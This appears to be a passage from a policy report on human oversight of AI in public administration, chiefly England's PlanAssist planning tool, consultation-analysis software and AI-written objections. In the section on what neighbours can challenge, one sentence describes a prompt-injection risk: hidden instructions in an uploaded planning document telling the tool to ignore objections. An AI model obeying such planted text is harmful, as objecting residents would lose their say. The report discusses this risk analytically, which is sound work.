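Caseworkers also rejected good suggestions. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they still rejected the right answer about a third of the time. With the two better groups of chatbots, caseworkers would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. This is some evidence for removing the human, but the test measured only part of the job. It gave caseworkers the client's circumstances in a few lines, whereas in practice they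 have to learn them by talking to the client. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers answered 85% of the test questions correctly, so accepting everything it suggested would still have produced many wrong answers.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot evaluation that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. It reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%, which is about the relative increase that Gosciak and colleagues found across all their chatbots, where average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%. Caseworkers in the pilot tended to use the chatbot less over time. A short trial in which suggestions appear automatically may therefore overstate both the benefits and the risks of a tool that staff have to choose to open.

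Magesh, Martin and colleagues tested language models with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official must send them questions. One model suggested topics to ask about and another drafted the questions, which the official could edit or delete. In a randomised trial using past claims, officials worked either with the models or unaided, and the state's quality reviewers assessed the results.

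Officials rated the models highly, and the questions they produced with them were much better than those in the historical files. But officials working without the models did just as well and took no longer. Perhaps people work more carefully in a trial, which would explain why even the unaided officials improved on the historical files. A department that compared its results before and after buying the software would have attributed that improvement to the software. The models may have made officials more consistent with one another, which would help claimants whose result currently depends on who handles their case, but only if the models do not lead everyone to miss the same question.

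### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm because it makes people more willing to accept faulty systems. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

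He also argues that oversight moves the blame from those who choose a system to those who operate it. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved some blame for failing to check the match, but they had not decided to buy a system that produced so many false matches.

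Green would keep human reviewers, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision suits one and show by experiment that its staff can oversee that particular system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before departments use surveillance technology. Under Green's rules, Amsterdam could still have tested Smart Check, but it would have needed the elected council's approval before using it on real applicants, instead of just informing councillors.

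One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. He mentions the Allegheny study but cites more studies with discouraging results. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the Allegheny study, that any system will sometimes fail and that staff who are free to contradict it can limit the damage. How well reviewers seem to perform also depends heavily on what they are compared with. The Los Angeles caseworkers did worse than a good chatbot would have done alone, but much better than caseworkers without a chatbot.

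Others accept much of the evidence but want a narrower remedy. The policy brief by Walter (2023) recommends relying on human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case in question, and The Parliament Magazine argues for compulsory tests of oversight. Both proposals resemble the first half of Green's but omit the democratic vote, which deals with systems people object to even when they work. For example, residents may not want to be under surveillance even if a reviewer corrects every mistake the system makes.

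Another reply is that reviewers serve purposes other than accuracy. *Better together* links human oversight to fairness, understood as accountability and empathy. A claimant who has lost a job may reasonably want to explain why to somebody who can understand and who must answer for the decision. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not show that they catch errors. Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, notes that adding a human may make decisions seem more legitimate even if it makes them worse. This supports Green, since the public may feel protected by a reviewer who does not protect them. Boehmer also warns that decision-makers can blame an opaque system for their own choices, so removing the reviewer would not stop leaders from avoiding responsibility.

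The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation" gives a reason to expect reviewers to become less capable over time. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where engineers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch for faults. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than one doing routine work, because something unusual has gone wrong, but automation takes away the practice that maintains this skill. Bainbridge adds that the first operators of an automated plant still benefit from years of running it by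 hand, experience their successors lack. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues provides one of the few measurements of this effect. It covered four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies, but where doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a relative fall of about a fifth.

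The result is worrying, but with samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.5 and 10.5 points. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the fall. The doctors were also very experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the software directing their attention and looked less carefully when it was off. The effect on patients would be the same, but a change of habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

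Bainbridge's point about successors applies to Allegheny County. The screeners who corrected the wrong scores had learned to judge cases before the program existed, and the study covered only its first 17 months. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. In Colorado, many officials had collected useful questions over their careers, and newer staff found it hard to write good ones. Magesh and colleagues hoped a model would help newcomers learn faster. It might, if they study its suggestions, but they might equally never learn to notice what a claimant has left out. An agency could find out by having some new staff regularly handle cases without the model, then later comparing them with new staff who always used it, on files with deliberate mistakes.

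### From benefit rules to planning judgements

These results apply more readily to caseworkers than to planners. Food assistance rules usually give a correct answer, so researchers can count mistakes, and the Los Angeles participants were caseworkers. But their job is to help people apply. The government staff who decide the applications have more training in each programme and might reject bad suggestions more often.

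Planning software can also get facts wrong, such as the distance between an extension and the window next door. An officer with the drawings can check that distance, much as the Allegheny screeners could check a family's history. But officers must also judge whether the extension darkens the neighbour's kitchen too much, and two competent officers may disagree. An experiment that counts right and wrong answers cannot show whether software has impaired that judgement.

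In other experiments that Green cites, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations in simulated court decisions, usually without their realising it. A planning tool that calculates lost daylight precisely but does not measure privacy might similarly lead officers to give too much weight to daylight. This could happen even if every figure in the tool's report were correct, so the power to override incorrect figures would not prevent it.

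The Polish study's findings are less certain to apply to planners. Finding growths on a screen is a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, while planning officers rely on site visits, local knowledge and negotiation, which software has so far taken over less completely. Officers are probably most likely to lose skill in the tasks they hand over entirely. An officer who always starts from a draft report, for example, may gradually get worse at deciding what the report should cover.

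### Conditions in which review worked

The Allegheny screeners had time to look into a case before deciding. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on software. Agencies often buy software so that staff can spend less time on each case. If an officer has to approve 100 recommendations in a seven-hour day, the officer has about four minutes for each, which may not be enough to read the file.

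Screeners also had the telephone call and the county's own records, which did not come through the program. They saw the score without an explanation or a list of the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that such a list might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to look at the original records. Agencies can protect independent judgement by asking staff for a provisional decision before they see the program's. Green reports that this has improved results in experiments, although it saves less time.

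Reviewers' authority to refuse depends on their employer as well as the law. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Allegheny's staff could refuse even a mandatory label, but dropping such a case required a supervisor's approval and going ahead with it did not, so agreeing was easier than refusing. That may be a sensible precaution when a child could be in danger, but in a fraud investigation the same rule would make it harder to drop a case against an innocent person.

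The evidence for recording reasons is weaker. Allegheny and some criminal justice agencies require a written justification for overrides, but Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues do suggest that people accept a machine's advice less readily when they have to answer for their decisions. If only overrides need a reason, a busy official can save time by agreeing, so an agency should also ask for reasons for a sample of cases where staff accepted the advice. The agency could then check whether overrides fall unevenly on different racial groups and tell staff which of their decisions turned out to be wrong. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never got such feedback. In child welfare, this feedback would always be incomplete, because a visit may show that an investigation was unnecessary,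 but nobody visits the families whose cases the screeners close.

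## AI assessment of planning applications in England

Fifteen English councils have joined the trial of PlanAssist, an AI tool that drafts a planning officer's assessment of a house extension. The government wants every council in England to have access to it by the end of 2027. A second tool, Extract, turns old planning documents into data that officers and other software can use. Extract does a simpler job, and its detailed public evaluation helps show what evidence is needed to judge PlanAssist.

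### Extract

Before deciding on a kitchen extension, a planning officer has to know which restrictions apply to the house. The tool Extract handles three kinds of record: conservation areas, which protect the character of a district; Article 4 directions, which require planning permission for work that normally doesn't need it; and tree preservation orders. Many of these records exist only as scans of old maps, some with handwritten notes. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of government AI specialists, built Extract with the housing ministry and opened it to all councils on 4 June 2026, according to i.AI's web page *Building better planning*.

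The officer uploads a scan to Extract. Language models, including Google's Gemini, read the text, and image-recognition software traces the boundaries, as Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit* explains. Extract uses street names and other landmarks to place an old map on a modern one. The officer corrects the draft before exporting it.

For *Extract evaluation*, i.AI tested the tool on 413 documents that people had digitised by hand and used the results to estimate how it would perform across England.

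| Type of record | What counts as a good draft | Expected share of good drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | At least 80% overlap with the hand-drawn area | 81–89% |
| Article 4 direction | At least 80% overlap with the hand-drawn area | 40–58% |
| Tree preservation order | At least 80% of trees and zones close to the right place | 58–72% |

Even a good draft can contain an error that matters to a household. Suppose Extract draws a protected rectangle 100 metres long in the right shape but 10 metres too far east. The drawn and correct rectangles share 90 metres out of a combined 110, an overlap of 82%, so the draft counts as good, but it leaves out any house in the westernmost 10 metres of the protected area.

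Extract gave different results when i.AI reran it on the same document. It failed on a conservation area in Camden because the map showed two such areas among many other coloured features. An officer in Stoke-on-Trent called its output "100% accurate" on a small sample, but i.AI concluded that Extract "is not suitable to be an automated solution".

*Extract is here* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), the ministry's launch announcement, reports that Extract can do in two minutes what takes an officer up to two hours. That would be a saving of up to 98%, but the two minutes cover only producing the draft. i.AI estimated the total saving at 40–55% after allowing for checking and correction.

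The government also expects Extract to save the average council about 255 hours. Google DeepMind describes this as an annual saving, which seems doubtful. The average council has roughly 620 of these documents, and at 50 minutes each they would take a little over 500 hours to digitise by hand. Halving that time would produce a one-off saving of about 255 hours, because each document needs to be digitised only once.

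By mid-June, 50 councils were using Extract and had processed more than 1,000 documents, out of an estimated 190,000 to 240,000 in England. Only 20–25% of the total were on the national Planning Data Platform, so for now an officer who finds no preservation order for a tree on the platform cannot assume that the tree is unprotected.

### A kitchen extension in PlanAssist

To choose PlanAssist's developers, the ministry asked bidders to build working prototypes, which planners helped to judge. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty won an £8.2 million contract in February 2026. Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing the tool in May under its original name, Augmented Planning Decisions.

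The developers' account, Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, and the news report *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (Blake, 2026) describe most of what happens to an application such as the one for the kitchen extension:

1. PlanAssist sorts the application and checks whether any drawings, statements or photographs are missing.
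2. It puts the facts about the site on one screen, including restrictions such as a tree preservation order.
3. It picks out the relevant national and local policies, gives a provisional view on whether the extension complies, and cites the passages so that the officer can check them.
4. It summarises the neighbours' letters and the planning history of the house.
5. It drafts the officer's report, with reasons and any conditions for permission.

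The officer is supposed to review every line, can rewrite the reasoning, and decides whether to approve or refuse the application, so the officer is "in the loop" in Danaher's terms.

Officials usually describe the draft as an "initial assessment", but it appears to include a recommended outcome. An image in GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form stamped "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The image may be only an illustration, but the ministry's press summary, MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026), mentions a newspaper report that the tool will suggest decisions and does not correct it.

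The ministry distinguishes between administrative work, which the tool will do, and judgement, which stays with the officer. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises that officers will still weigh the effect on people's homes, "and that will not change". In practice the two kinds of work overlap. If the tool's draft gives three paragraphs to an extension's roof tiles and one line to the neighbour's daylight, it implies that the tiles matter more. The officer can reverse that emphasis only after noticing it, and experiments give mixed evidence on whether human reviewers do notice.

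Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. The architects' firm Urbanist Architecture points out in *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) that an officer can check a misquoted policy against the original, but a report that never mentions a restriction may look complete. The danger is greater while so many restrictions are missing from the national data.

### What the 58% measures

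The best-known result from the trial comes from Google DeepMind. In *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, Larter and Thacker (2026) announced on 31 October that PlanAssist reduces assessment times for householder applications by "up to 58%". According to Urbanist Architecture, the government reports a 58% cut in time spent on key planning tasks, and Google describes the figure as an average. "Up to 58%" could instead mean the best result in one council, with much smaller savings elsewhere.

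The figure therefore comes from the organisations that paid for the tool and built it. Blake notes that nobody has independently verified its source or scope. Neither Blake nor Urbanist Architecture gives the number of applications it is based on, an error rate, or how often officers disagreed with the drafts. It is unclear whether the 58% allows for all the time officers spent checking and correcting the drafts, which made a large difference to the estimate for Extract.

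To fill this gap, the ministry would need to publish separate results for approvals and refusals. As with Haidian's alarms, a single accuracy figure could be high despite many mistakes about the rarer outcome, here the 13% of applications that councils refuse. Suppose PlanAssist agreed with officers in 950 of 1,000 cases, and in the other 50 it recommended approval for an extension that the officer refused. It would be 95% accurate overall but would have missed 50 of the 130 refusals, or 38%.

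High agreement might also mean that officers were accepting whatever the tool suggested. A better test would give the same applications to officers working without PlanAssist and compare the two sets of reports. It should also measure how often unaided officers disagree with one another. It could include applications where the tool's draft leaves out a restriction or a strong objection, to see which officers find it. Running one application through the tool several times would show whether its output is consistent enough to support the ministry's promise of more consistent decisions.

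The government has published this kind of evidence before, from the evaluation of Extract and from a six-week project with Faculty in 2024. MHCLG Digital's *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence to streamline the planning process* (2024) introduced the Faculty project, which included a chatbot that answered questions about councils' local plans. UKAuthority's *Digital Planning team claims breakthroughs with AI* reports that the chatbot was right 76% of the time about how long a plan lasted, 59% about how many homes the council expected, and 43% about climate change. Those results are far too old to indicate how well PlanAssist works, but they showed readers clearly where the chatbot was weak.

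In June the ministry planned to add nine or ten councils if the first tests went well. It later added 12: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They are joining in three groups during a 12-month trial on live applications, so some may not be using the tool yet. Councils will be free to decline the tool when it becomes available nationally.

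### From eight weeks to nearly instant

The ministry hopes to cut the time for a householder decision from eight weeks to four. A 58% cut in officers' working time does not guarantee this, because an application spends most of those weeks waiting. If an officer spends five hours assessing the kitchen extension, PlanAssist would save just under three. The homeowner would get a decision only hours earlier, unless the application had been waiting for an officer to become free.

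When applications are queued, saving a few hours on each one can shorten the wait by weeks. Suppose an officer has 35 hours a week for householder applications, seven new ones arrive every week, and 28 are waiting. At five hours each, the officer finishes seven a week and the queue never shrinks. At 2.1 hours each, the officer can finish more than 16 a week and clear the queue in about three weeks. But the tool would do little to speed up an application delayed by a late reply from a highways engineer or by an architect who has to redraw the plans.

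The usual 21-day public consultation also limits how quickly a council can decide. A four-week target leaves at most seven days afterwards, which may be enough if the officer has done most of the work beforehand. MHCLG Digital also describes a "long-term goal of near instant processing for routine decisions", but a council could not lawfully decide the kitchen extension almost instantly while the consultation period applies. The ministry may mean only the work that remains after consultation, or it may expect the rules to change, but it does not specify which in its announcement.

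In the same announcement, the ministry promises that a human officer will always be involved. Both statements can be true if the officer's part becomes very quick. An officer who signs a finished report within a minute of receiving it still makes the decision, but could hardly have looked at the drawings, read the letters and considered the effect on the kitchen next door. The assurance would mean more if the ministry also promised officers a minimum time for each case, although that would reduce the saving.

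### The case for speed

When planning decisions are delayed, a family may put off having a child or taking in an elderly parent until it knows whether it can build another bedroom. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, told the ministry that planning backlogs had significantly delayed projects at 80% of architects' practices, and that more than 10% had abandoned projects. Architects have an interest in quicker permissions, but they also see how delays affect their clients.

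Planning departments are short of people with the right skills. *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays* (Eichler, 2026) reports research by the engineering consultancy AtkinsRéalis in which 69% of respondents named councils' limited resources as the main cause of delay. MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026) found that departments have grown on average and are finding it somewhat easier to keep staff, but recruitment problems remain widespread and skills gaps still affect the service. A tool that searches policies and fills in routine parts of a report could give experienced officers more time for difficult cases.

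How much time the tool could free depends on how much of officers' time householder applications, such as those for house extensions, take up now. The government press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) puts them at nearly 70% of all applications, and MHCLG Digital puts them, along with some other types, at about 70% of an officer's workload. But in the ministry's statistics, they made up 49% of decisions in early 2026. An extension takes less work than a housing estate, so householder applications probably account for a smaller share of officers' time than of cases. A 58% cut in the time spent assessing them would free 41% of an officer's week if they take up 70% of it now, or 20% if they take up 35%.

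Ministers link the tool to their target of 1.5 million new homes. Applications such as kitchen extensions add no homes, so the tool would help meet the target only if councils spent the time it saves on larger developments. A council under financial pressure could instead leave a vacant post unfilled, which would save money but not reduce the backlog of larger developments.

Councils can also speed up planning without using software to recommend decisions. Milton Keynes uses an AI tool to check that applicants have submitted the right documents, and reports an average saving of about eight days per application (City AM's *Councils turn to AI to boost housebuilding*). According to i.AI, modern planning software that uses well-organised data has cut invalid applications by 60% and total processing time by 45%. These figures come from organisations promoting the technology, but they suggest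 that much of the delay happens before an officer starts to assess an application.

The ministry is now consulting on a compulsory format for application data. MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) explains that applicants enter information in different ways and officers lose time chasing missing details. Official figures for the number of applications councils receive each year also differ, from about 350,000 in the June press release to more than 500,000 in the November consultation, perhaps because the two sources count different types of application. A standard form would help applicants, officers and neighbours whether or not a council adopts PlanAssist, and people could easily spot mistakes in it.

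### Officers and elected committees

The National Scheme of Delegation, which sets new rules on whether officers or committees decide planning applications, came into force on 31 October 2026, the same day that DeepMind announced the 58% figure. The scheme does not depend on PlanAssist, which affects how officers prepare decisions, and it applies even in councils that have never used the tool.

Under the scheme, councillors have less scope to "call in" an application (ask for the committee to decide it). The Local Government Association (LGA) objects that a single national scheme cannot suit every council, particularly those covering large areas or places where one development has a big local effect. It wants councils to choose their own arrangements, and it wants the review due in 2028 brought forward. Eichler reports that Councillor Carl Cashman, the LGA's planning spokesperson, supports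 a more efficient system but does not think these plans will produce one.

Officers were already making 96% of decisions in 2024, so the ministry can argue that the change is small. But the applications that reached a committee were probably more disputed than most, and losing the committee route could matter a great deal to the few people who would have used it. The possibility of a call-in may also have made some officers and applicants take objections more seriously, an effect the 96% figure does not measure.

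The scheme is only five weeks old, and any combined effect of it and PlanAssist on residents is inferred. An AI summary might omit a neighbour's objection about daylight. Before the scheme, the neighbour could have asked a councillor to call in the application, and the committee might then have discussed the objection in public. Ordinary house extensions can no longer go to committee, so the officer's review, already the last check in most cases, is now always the last check before the council grants permission.

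Researchers could separate the effect of PlanAssist from that of the delegation scheme. They could study the scheme by itself in councils without PlanAssist. The 12 new trial councils are joining at different times, so researchers could also compare how often officers ask for design changes after neighbours object in councils already using the tool and in those still waiting for it. The comparison would be imperfect, because councils that take part in a trial may already have better data or keener staff than others.

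### What a neighbour can see and challenge

The neighbour can still look at the drawings, send comments and read the officer's report. If PlanAssist drafted the report, the neighbour cannot tell from the text which judgements the officer made and which the officer left unchanged from the draft. This matters because the report is the main record of why the objection failed.

PlanAssist records its work at every step. The record could show which drawings the tool used, which policies it cited and what the officer changed, but a model's written account of its reasoning may not explain how it reached a recommendation. Larter and Thacker describe the record as support for the planning officer and do not mention public access. If councils published the tool's first draft beside the final report, the neighbour could see whether the officer had added anything about daylight.

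Some mistakes would be hard to find without such a record. Urbanist Architecture warns that a summary may favour polished letters over a badly written one that makes a valid point, and that an assessment may rely on a drawing the applicant has since replaced. An applicant could also hide instructions in an uploaded document that tell the software to ignore objections. Google Cloud says its protected environment reduces this risk, according to Computer Weekly. Secure hosting helps keep data private, but the tool still has to read what applicants upload.

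Appeals will reveal only some of PlanAssist's errors. If it wrongly recommends refusal and the officer agrees, the homeowner can appeal and an inspector will look at the case again. Neighbours cannot appeal against a wrong approval, so a council could have a good record on appeal while its officers were approving too many harmful extensions. To find out, somebody would have to recheck a random sample of approvals and visit the neighbours.

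The ministry has involved planners closely in the design and consulted the Planning Inspectorate, but its account of the project describes no comparable role for residents. Elected politicians have begun to look at the subject. In late November, the London Assembly announced in *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* that its planning committee would continue investigating the use of AI in London planning. Five of the 15 trial councils are London boroughs. The Assembly does not run their planning departments, but it could ask them how many drafts their officers have rejected and why.

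## Software that reads, writes or simulates public comments

The program PlanAssist summarises a few neighbours' letters about a house extension. Other programs sort tens of thousands of responses to national consultations. Residents and campaigners also use AI to write their comments to officials. Researchers have built simulations in which language models, rather than real people, play the residents.

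### Sorting responses into themes

The British government runs about 500 public consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million analysing the responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government web page. i.AI, the team that built Extract, made a tool called Consult to reduce the cost. Consult proposes themes that recur in the responses, such as cost or safety, and officials choose which to use. Consult then labels each response with the themes it mentions and displays the results on a dashboard.

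In the first live evaluation, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The tool had an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision (P), the share of the tool's labels that were right, with recall (R), the share of the right labels that it found:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If the tool's precision and recall were both 0.76, about a quarter of the labels it assigned would be wrong, and it would miss about a quarter of the labels it should have assigned. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds. Since the reviewers were correcting the tool's answers, some of their agreement with it may have been due to automation bias.

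The tool's mistakes had a negligible effect on which themes ranked highest. That is useful if officials want to know which concerns are common, but planning decisions depend on what a comment contains. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a housing proposal. Hundreds mention traffic, 80 have general worries about flooding, and one retired engineer reports that a drain under the site has collapsed. The engineer's response may be the only one that should change the decision. If the responses should have 2,000 labels in all and the tool misses the engineer's, recall falls by 0.05 percentage points and the ranking stays the same. Even if the tool labels the response correctly, officials might overlook it among the 80 general worries.

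DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release from Britain's technology department, announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response. They would still check the themes and search the responses through the dashboard. These checks work best for problems that officials already know about. If one engineer among 1,000 respondents reported a collapsed drain, nobody would think to search for it, and reading a random 100 responses would have a 10% chance of finding the report. Reading every response that contains a specific fact about the site would be more useful, although software would probably have to pick these out too.

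In a larger trial, for the Independent Water Commission, Consult sorted 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per response, so they cannot have read them all. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. If a question has two possible answers and the groups disagree, either answer will match one of them. But the low agreement between the groups also shows that sorting by hand is unreliable.

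In Greater Cambridge, a tool called PlanAI summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). Raymond, Nummi and colleagues surveyed 34 planners in Finland for *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning* (2025) and found that they saw potential in using AI to analyse residents' feedback. Most had never used AI for this, so their answers are better evidence of what planners expect than of what works. Raymond and colleagues warn that analysing large amounts of data can still overlook parts of the population.

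Residents can use similar software to read one another's comments. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, tested a tool called VoicesView with 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle. It finds ten council-meeting comments on a chosen subject, summarises them, and links every statement in the summary to a transcript and video. Readers can check each statement this way, but they cannot easily tell what the summary leaves out. The tool also ignores comments shorter than 200 characters, about one in eight, to exclude remarks such as "Can you hear me now?" This rule would also exclude a wheelchair user's short comment that the new library had no ramp.

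After using VoicesView, 74% of participants correctly answered a question about how council meetings work, up from 53%. The share who felt local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%, although the council had not responded to anything they said. The study did not test whether the tool gave them more influence.

### Writing objections for residents

Objector, a British service, charges £45 to scan a planning application for possible breaches of policy and write letters and speeches for the resident. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, charges £99 for a letter. Objector's co-founder Hannah George says the service "levels the playing field" for people who cannot afford planning consultants, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*.

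AI can make a real person's comment more likely to count. With its help, a neighbour who would have complained about a spoiled view might write instead about lost daylight, which the planning officer has to consider.

The same technology can produce far more text than officials have time to read. Peters reports in *Drowning AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign generated at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 emails, apparently written by AI, about one application for new homes. The emails included an error-filled 160-page report on the applicant's 35-page transport statement.

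In England, 1,588 letters that make the same three points should carry no more weight than one letter that makes them. But a planning officer still has to read them all to find out whether any makes a different point. At two minutes each, that would take about 53 hours, more than a working week. Mass objections can therefore reduce the attention that other comments get, including those from next-door neighbours.

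The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, has responded with instructions addressed partly to AI platforms. Its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* tells platforms to disclose that AI helped with the text, not to invent policies or court cases, and to prompt users to remove anything they do not understand. This is sensible advice for honest users, but a company that wants to flood a council with objections can ignore it.

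False identities do a different kind of harm. Aldo d'Aponte, the chief executive of a property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to create objections to the London nightclub Heaven from invented neighbours. According to Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, the court gave him a 12-month conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £111 in total. A neighbour's letter saying that their children cannot sleep is evidence about noise as well as an opinion. If the neighbour is invented, an officer may give weight to something that never happened.

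Numbers probably matter more when a board treats comments as a measure of public opinion. In 2025 Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments, generated through an AI-powered platform called CiviClick, against proposed pollution rules, and later scrapped them. Government Technology, republishing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the comments may have swayed the decision, but this is hard to establish. Campaigners for the rules allege that some comments used residents' names without their consent. California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many did, or who paid for the comment campaign. State lawmakers have also asked for an investigation, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*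 (2026).

It makes more sense for officials to check whether the named person exists and agreed to the comment than to discount every comment that reads as if AI wrote it. Discounting those comments would penalize people who needed help with their English and miss forgers who edit the text. If 10% of comments were forged, contacting 30 randomly chosen commenters would have a 96% chance of finding at least one forgery. It would not identify the rest, so an agency that found one would have to check many more or stop relying on the total number of comments.

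### A land-use plan made with simulated residents

Some researchers simulate residents because real consultation is slow and expensive. Zhou and Jin (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, created 1,000 artificial residents for each of two districts in Beijing. A language model played each resident from a profile based on census data and listed the kinds of facility that resident needed most. In each round, 50 simulated residents discussed a draft plan while the others listened, and a planner agent then revised it. In one district, the final plan put 79% of the facilities the simulated residents needed within 500 metres of their homes, compared with 65% for a plan by professional planners. But the professionals had no residents' opinions to work from, and the needs used to compare the plans came from the same language model that took part in the discussion.

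A later system replaces the discussion with a simulated day in the neighbourhood. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LiPUP-MA*, which they have since revised with newer models, applied it to part of Daxing in Beijing and part of Adlershof in Berlin:

1. They divided each neighbourhood into areas with a single land use, such as housing, a school or a park. The program could change 55 of the 68 areas in Beijing and 30 of the 48 in Berlin.
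2. They created 300 residents for each neighbourhood from census statistics. A language model simulated a day in each resident's life, in five-minute steps.
3. After each trip, the agent commented on the place it had left, the place it had reached and the journey between them. The program stored the comments by location.
4. A planner agent looked for places with many complaints, checked maps and distances, and tried out changes. It kept those that improved the plan's scores, up to a limit of 30% of the changeable areas.
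5. The residents then lived for a day under the new plan. The team repeated the whole process three times.

In Beijing, for example, agents found an industrial strip useful for work but far from shops, shade and places to rest. The planner agent turned three industrial sites into a park, a recreation area and offices, but nobody consulted the real owners or the people who worked there.

The table compares the original plans with those from the third cycle.

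| Measure | Beijing, original | Beijing, final | Berlin, original | Berlin, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic services within 500 metres of home | 41% | 77% | 36% | 64% |
| Residents within 300 metres of a park | 43% | 71% | 54% | 80% |
| Preferred land uses within 500 metres of home | 37% | 80% | 27% | 60% |
| Average length of a trip | 448 m | 364 m | 652 m | 564 m |
| Residents' satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.57 | 3.12 |

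The planner agent had access to the first three scores while it tested changes, and unsurprisingly they rose most. In Beijing, the share of preferred land uses near home more than doubled, but satisfaction rose by only 0.11 points. Even that rise is uncertain. In each cycle, the team produced five plans, chose the one with the best average on the first three scores, and simulated life under it only once, so they cannot tell how much satisfaction would vary between simulations.

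Ni and colleagues showed that the comments affected the plan, since the results got worse when they attached the comments to the wrong places. But they never compared the simulated residents with real ones. Three researchers from the project rated the satisfaction of 50 simulated residents, and the language model's ratings agreed with theirs 86% of the time. This tests whether the model rates an invented day as a researcher would, not whether people in Daxing spend their days that way or are bothered by the same things. Ni and colleagues state that any real use would need public deliberation and validation by the affected communities.

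*Intelli-Planner* (2026) describes a similar system and does report a check with ordinary residents, which found an 86% match on 50 samples. However, the check tested whether people endorsed the reasoning behind the model's statements, and a resident who finds a statement reasonable might still have said something else if asked first.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with 843 Americans who had rated proposals for affordable housing on a four-point scale. When the development moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, people's support fell by 0.47 points on average, and by 0.29 points more among homeowners than among renters. Only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, reproduced this owner–renter gap closely enough to pass the researchers' test, but it made large errors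 that its average didn't show.

| | Owner–renter gap, real people | Owner–renter gap, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Republicans | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Independents | 0.33 | 0.50 |
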